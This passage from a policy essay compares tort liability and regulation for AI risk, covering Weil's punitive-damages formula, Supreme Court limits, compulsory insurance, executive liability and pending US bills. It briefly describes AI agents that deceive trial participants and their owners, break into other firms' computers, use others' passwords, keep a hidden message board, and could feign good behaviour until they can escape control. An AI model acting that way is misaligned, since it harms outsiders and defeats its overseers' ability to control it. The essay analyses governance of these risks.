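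Liability usually costs less to enforce than regulation. Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts examine a company's precautions only if it has caused harm, while regulators have to check companies that may never cause any. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents like the refrigeration agent. Inspecting them all at $20,000 each would cost $200 million a year. If ten of them had accidents in a year and each lawsuit cost $2 million, liability would cost $20 million. But there are only a few leading AI developers. Inspecting five of them, even at $20 million each, would cost $100 million a year, while a 1 per cent annual chance of a $500 billion disaster is an expected loss of $5 billion a year.

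These considerations suggest relying mainly on liability for the many companies that use AI in ordinary ways, and adding regulation for the few that could cause a catastrophe. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* similarly concludes that, in other industries, liability suits ordinary accidents, while direct regulation suits major hazards to health and the environment.

Liability and regulation can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that regulation alone fails because regulators know too little, and liability alone fails because some companies can't pay or are never sued. Using both is generally better. For example, a regulator could require a firm to limit compressor starts, which is cheap and easy to check, while liability encourages precautions that only the firm would think of.

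Gabriel Weil, the law professor who worries that nobody may be liable for rogue agents, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should have the central role. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until governments wrote proper regulations. To defend his view, Weil needs a way to charge companies for disasters whose damages they could never pay.

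### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil's solution is punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation to punish or deter. Courts would award them when an AI system caused a small accident and the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, a system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The company can afford to compensate them, but their injuries show that it released a system that would deceive people and might have done something much worse.

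Suppose a developer releases a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, but the developer ignores most of it because it could never pay $1 trillion. The model also has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking into another company's computers and doing $50 million of damage. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after such a break-in, the developer would face an expected $100 million in punitive damages. It would then have a reason to spend $30 million on a precaution that halved both risks.

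In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the amount:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

- *S* is the punitive damages that one claimant receives.
- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, which is $100 million in the example.
- *CP* is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm that the conduct was expected to cause. Here, *CP* is $50 million and *CT* is a tenth of that, or $5 million, so the ratio is 10.
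- *EP* measures how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of disaster, and *EA* is the average for all the accidents the conduct might cause. If halving the risk of a break-in also halves the risk of disaster, *EP* is 1. If it reduces the risk of disaster by only 10 per cent, *EP* is 0.2. The example has only one kind of accident, so *EP* and *EA* are equal.

The formula therefore gives $100 million × 10 × 1, or $1 billion.

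Weil suggests that a jury could estimate *CT* from the harm the system has done, because its owner will probably withdraw it after the accident. In the example, this method would defeat his purpose. The actual harm is $50 million, so *CP* and *CT* would be equal and the award would fall to $100 million. The developer has only a 1 in 10 chance of paying it, so it would expect to pay $10 million for a risk valued at $100 million. The method works for a system that causes so many small accidents that their total cost is predictable, but not for one that rarely causes accidents.

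The formula also discourages companies from preventing only the small accidents. If the developer halved the chance of a break-in but not the chance of disaster, *CT* would fall by half and the award would double to $2 billion, so the developer's expected payment would still be $100 million.

The last ratio could produce surprising awards. A limit on compressor starts would prevent another blackout, but it wouldn't make the model inside the refrigeration agent less likely to cause a global disaster. Teaching the model not to use other people's passwords might reduce that risk. So the electricity company could receive far more in punitive damages for each dollar of harm than the family of the man who died. That difference makes sense as deterrence, but many jurors would find it very hard to accept.

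### What American courts could award

Current American law would not allow most of these awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants courts to award them even against a company that was careful. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, he said that courts are unlikely to make this change on their own. A state legislature could make it, within constitutional limits.

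The US Supreme Court limited punitive damages in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against a driver it insured, and a Utah jury awarded him and his wife $145 million in punitive damages. Their compensation was $1 million after the trial judge reduced it. Utah's highest court justified the punitive damages partly on the grounds that State Farm would be punished for such conduct in at most one case out of 50,000. Weil similarly wants to increase awards to make up for harms that companies never pay for. The Supreme Court rejected the award, saying that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional and that the limit may be lower when the compensation is already large. It thought State Farm's punitive damages should probably be about equal to the compensation.

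The table applies these ratios to the developer, whose model needs to carry $1 billion in punitive damages after an accident.

| Harm done by the accident | Ratio needed | Share of the $100 million risk the developer pays for if the limit is 9 to 1 | Share if the limit is 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 200 to 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| $50 million | 20 to 1 | 45% | 5% |
| $300 million | 3.3 to 1 | 100% | 30% |

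Weil's proposal therefore works worst for small accidents, which are also the warnings that a company would most want to take seriously.

A second ruling is an even bigger obstacle. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. The jury may treat danger to the public as evidence that the company behaved especially badly, but it can't set damages to punish the company for that danger. It can also consider potential harm, but only to the claimant, and nearly all of the $1 trillion loss would fall on other people. If the claimant would have died in the disaster, a court could perhaps add the value of her life, but even nine times the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million is only $123 million.

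Weil thinks a statute would help by giving companies fair warning, which is one of the Supreme Court's concerns. It would not resolve the objection about people who are not part of the lawsuit. A legislature could perhaps avoid that objection by having the state collect the money as a penalty on behalf of everyone at risk, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

### Could a jury estimate the odds?

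A jury would also have to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. Weil suggests starting with particular ways the system could cause a disaster. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it, and the chance that it would do it if it could. If both are 1 per cent, the combined risk is 1 in 10,000. Adding up these risks would give a minimum for the total risk, because the evaluators might have missed other ways.

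The jury would have to judge the risk by what the company knew, or should have known, when it released the system. This is difficult after an accident, which makes it more likely that the system was dangerous all along but less likely that it will cause a catastrophe, since its owner will now withdraw it. Weil proposes that jurors ignore both changes, but they may not be able to when they have just heard how an AI agent deceived its owner.

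He argues that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they don't tend to err in one direction, because a company's decisions depend on the amount it expects to pay on average. But errors about small probabilities may not cancel out. Suppose three equally likely juries would put the risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the middle estimate is correct. They would award $10 billion, $1 billion and $100 million, an average of $3.7 billion. The developer would expect to pay nearly four times too much, even though the juries were as likely to guess too low as too high.

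Trout also objects that an award based on a jury's guess gives a developer little guidance about what to fix, so spending on better lawyers may look less risky than spending on a safer model. The experts behind his proposed training fee would also be guessing, but their guesses would apply to every developer and come early enough for a developer to respond.

### Catastrophes without a warning

The $1 billion award was possible because the model was 1,000 times as likely to cause a break-in as a disaster. If it were only ten times as likely, the award for each break-in would have to be $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, and no insurer would cover it. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies seem to stop at about $10 billion. With ten break-ins for every disaster, $10 billion awards could account for a disaster costing only $100 billion.

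Some of the most dangerous AI systems might give no warning, because a system with the goal of escaping human control could behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that his proposal would not work well if the people running AI companies expected few warnings. In that case, he would consider requiring government approval for new models, as the United States does for drugs.

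The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 suggest that some dangerous behaviour appears before it causes a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of disaster, because if someone used an AI model to make a contagious virus, the first successful attempt could be catastrophic.

### Proof of funds

Compulsory insurance would make a company satisfy an insurer before it took the risk, even if its executives thought the danger was imaginary. Weil wants developers to have cover before they train or release a model, and to carry more of it for more dangerous models. Courts cannot impose this requirement, so it would need legislation.

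The United States has a similar rule for rocket launches. Regulators estimate the largest loss a launch could plausibly cause, and the launch company must show it has insurance or other funds to cover that loss. The required coverage for injuries and damage to the public is at most $500 million. Regulators can estimate the loss because they know roughly where debris from a failed rocket would fall, but nobody can predict the damage from a new AI model in this way.

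A legislature would also have to decide how much insurance to require. OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, so a $10 billion requirement might amount to a ban if insurers refused to sell that much. Letting companies set aside their own money instead would avoid this. Anthropic could have put $10 billion into a protected account in September and still had more than $120 billion in cash and investments. But nobody outside the company would have examined the model, and the $10 billion would cover only 2 per cent of a $500 billion disaster.

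Requiring proof of funds would do more good at the refrigeration firm. With $56 million at stake, the firm would buy the $50,000 device that staggers the restarts. The requirement could therefore be far below $300 million and still prevent most blackouts, but some careful small firms could not raise the money.

### Making executives answer personally

An executive can't pay for a catastrophe either, but personal liability can still change her decisions because the company pays for the precautions. Suppose the chief executive of the company that refuses to spend $1 billion on halving a 1 per cent annual risk were personally liable for up to $100 million. Halving the risk would save her an average of $500,000 a year in damages, and it would cost her almost nothing if she were a hired manager. But if she owned 2 per cent of the company, her share of the cost would be $20 million, and she would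 still refuse. Personal damages may therefore influence a hired manager more than a founder. They would influence neither if the company or its insurer could pay the damages for them.

A prison sentence is harder to pass on to someone else than financial liability. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning but had the power to make sure it was done. He was fined $250, and imprisoning someone on the same basis would be much harder to justify, especially if they could not have prevented the harm. A company might also appoint a safety officer mainly to take the blame.

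A fairer rule would punish an executive for something she did before the disaster, such as lying to a regulator. A New York bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0 would move in this direction by requiring a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, according to PYMNTS. An officer who has to sign a statement about her company's safety tests has a reason to find out whether anyone ran them. Prosecutors could charge her with a false statement without waiting for a catastrophe, though honest ignorance would be a defence if the law punished only deliberate lies.

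### The laws and bills

Several American measures would regulate developers before a catastrophe.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or sometimes 24 |
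| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | Yearly outside audits, daily fines and certification by a senior officer |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in mid-September 2026 | Risk plans, incident reports and independent audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Keep the ability to shut systems down |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Privately pitched to members of Congress by October 2026 | Testing, independent evaluation and court-ordered suspension |

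New York's law is close to taking effect. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California uses the same computing and revenue thresholds.

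The blackout killed one man and cost $300 million, so it would not meet the thresholds. The largest developers could easily pay for a $1 billion loss, so the thresholds identify harms that legislators want to prevent, whether or not the company could afford them.

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its registration portal, and that on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, but they don't need approval to release it. Large developers must also send regulators regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries are useful because internal use can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

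The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Anthropic could easily afford these fines, since its third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day. But a fine of $3 million a day would total $90 million in a month, nearly as much as the $100 million expected loss in the trillion-dollar example. A modest fine can therefore deter a company as much as a huge damages award if the company is sure to pay the fine but probably won't have to pay the award.

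Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Congress may replace all three states' laws. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the federal package would "federalize" them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). For three years, the package would also override other state rules about how developers build models, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. President Trump has tried to weaken state laws without Congress, though an executive order cannot override them as an act of Congress can. His December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court (Mondaq, *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*).

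The FRONTIER Act contains the package's rules on catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it with Trahan's support on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

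### Who audits, and who can stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license private organisations to audit developers. An earlier draft required two audits a year for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, says that auditors would compete to find better methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any auditor whose work proved unreliable.

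Auditors may also compete for clients by being lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators would still want to be hired again.

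An audit accomplishes little if nobody can act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), and certain developers would have to maintain the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Such a switch would work on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not on copies of an open-source model or an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

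Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make it harder to order a shutdown. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Only a federal judge could suspend the model, at the department's request.

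Anthropic would benefit from that last restriction, because in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

There is a good argument for requiring imminent danger before a shutdown. Suppose that stopping a popular model would cost its customers $200 million a day. A 1 per cent annual chance of a $500 billion disaster is about $14 million of expected harm a day, so a shutdown would be worth its cost only if the danger rose roughly fifteenfold. But a constant 1 per cent risk still amounts to $5 billion of expected harm a year, and it may never look imminent. Cheaper measures could reduce it, such as restricting what the model can access or requiring the $1 billion safety programme. Fathom wants the FRONTIER Act to give the government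 more power to impose such measures before a catastrophe is close.

### Do regulators know any more than the owner?

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that regulators can't write good safety rules when experts disagree about how large the risks are and how to reduce them. Once a company meets the rules, it has little reason to do more, whereas liability gives developers a reason to use what they know and keep looking for better precautions.

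This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules. If Congress had required particular safeguards in 2024, some of them would probably be useless against thousands of agents working together. It is a weaker objection to rules that make companies produce information. A regulator can require a test, demand the results and compare them with other developers' results without knowing how to make a model safe. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found their agents' message board and let the test continue. A regulator wouldn't have needed to understand the agents better than the staff did to insist on a pause until someone could explain what the agents were doing.

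Weil's proposal also needs somebody to understand the risk. A jury that has to decide whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 has the same problem as a regulator, with less time and expertise. It has the advantage of knowing about an accident, but regulators can also learn from accidents if companies have to report them, and from near misses that harmed nobody.

Weil accepts that some regulation may be useful, provided it doesn't replace liability. He told AXRP that any new law should include a savings clause, stating that following the regulations does not take away victims' right to sue. With such a clause, a company that had passed every audit would still have a reason to investigate a danger its auditors had missed, if it had enough money to lose.
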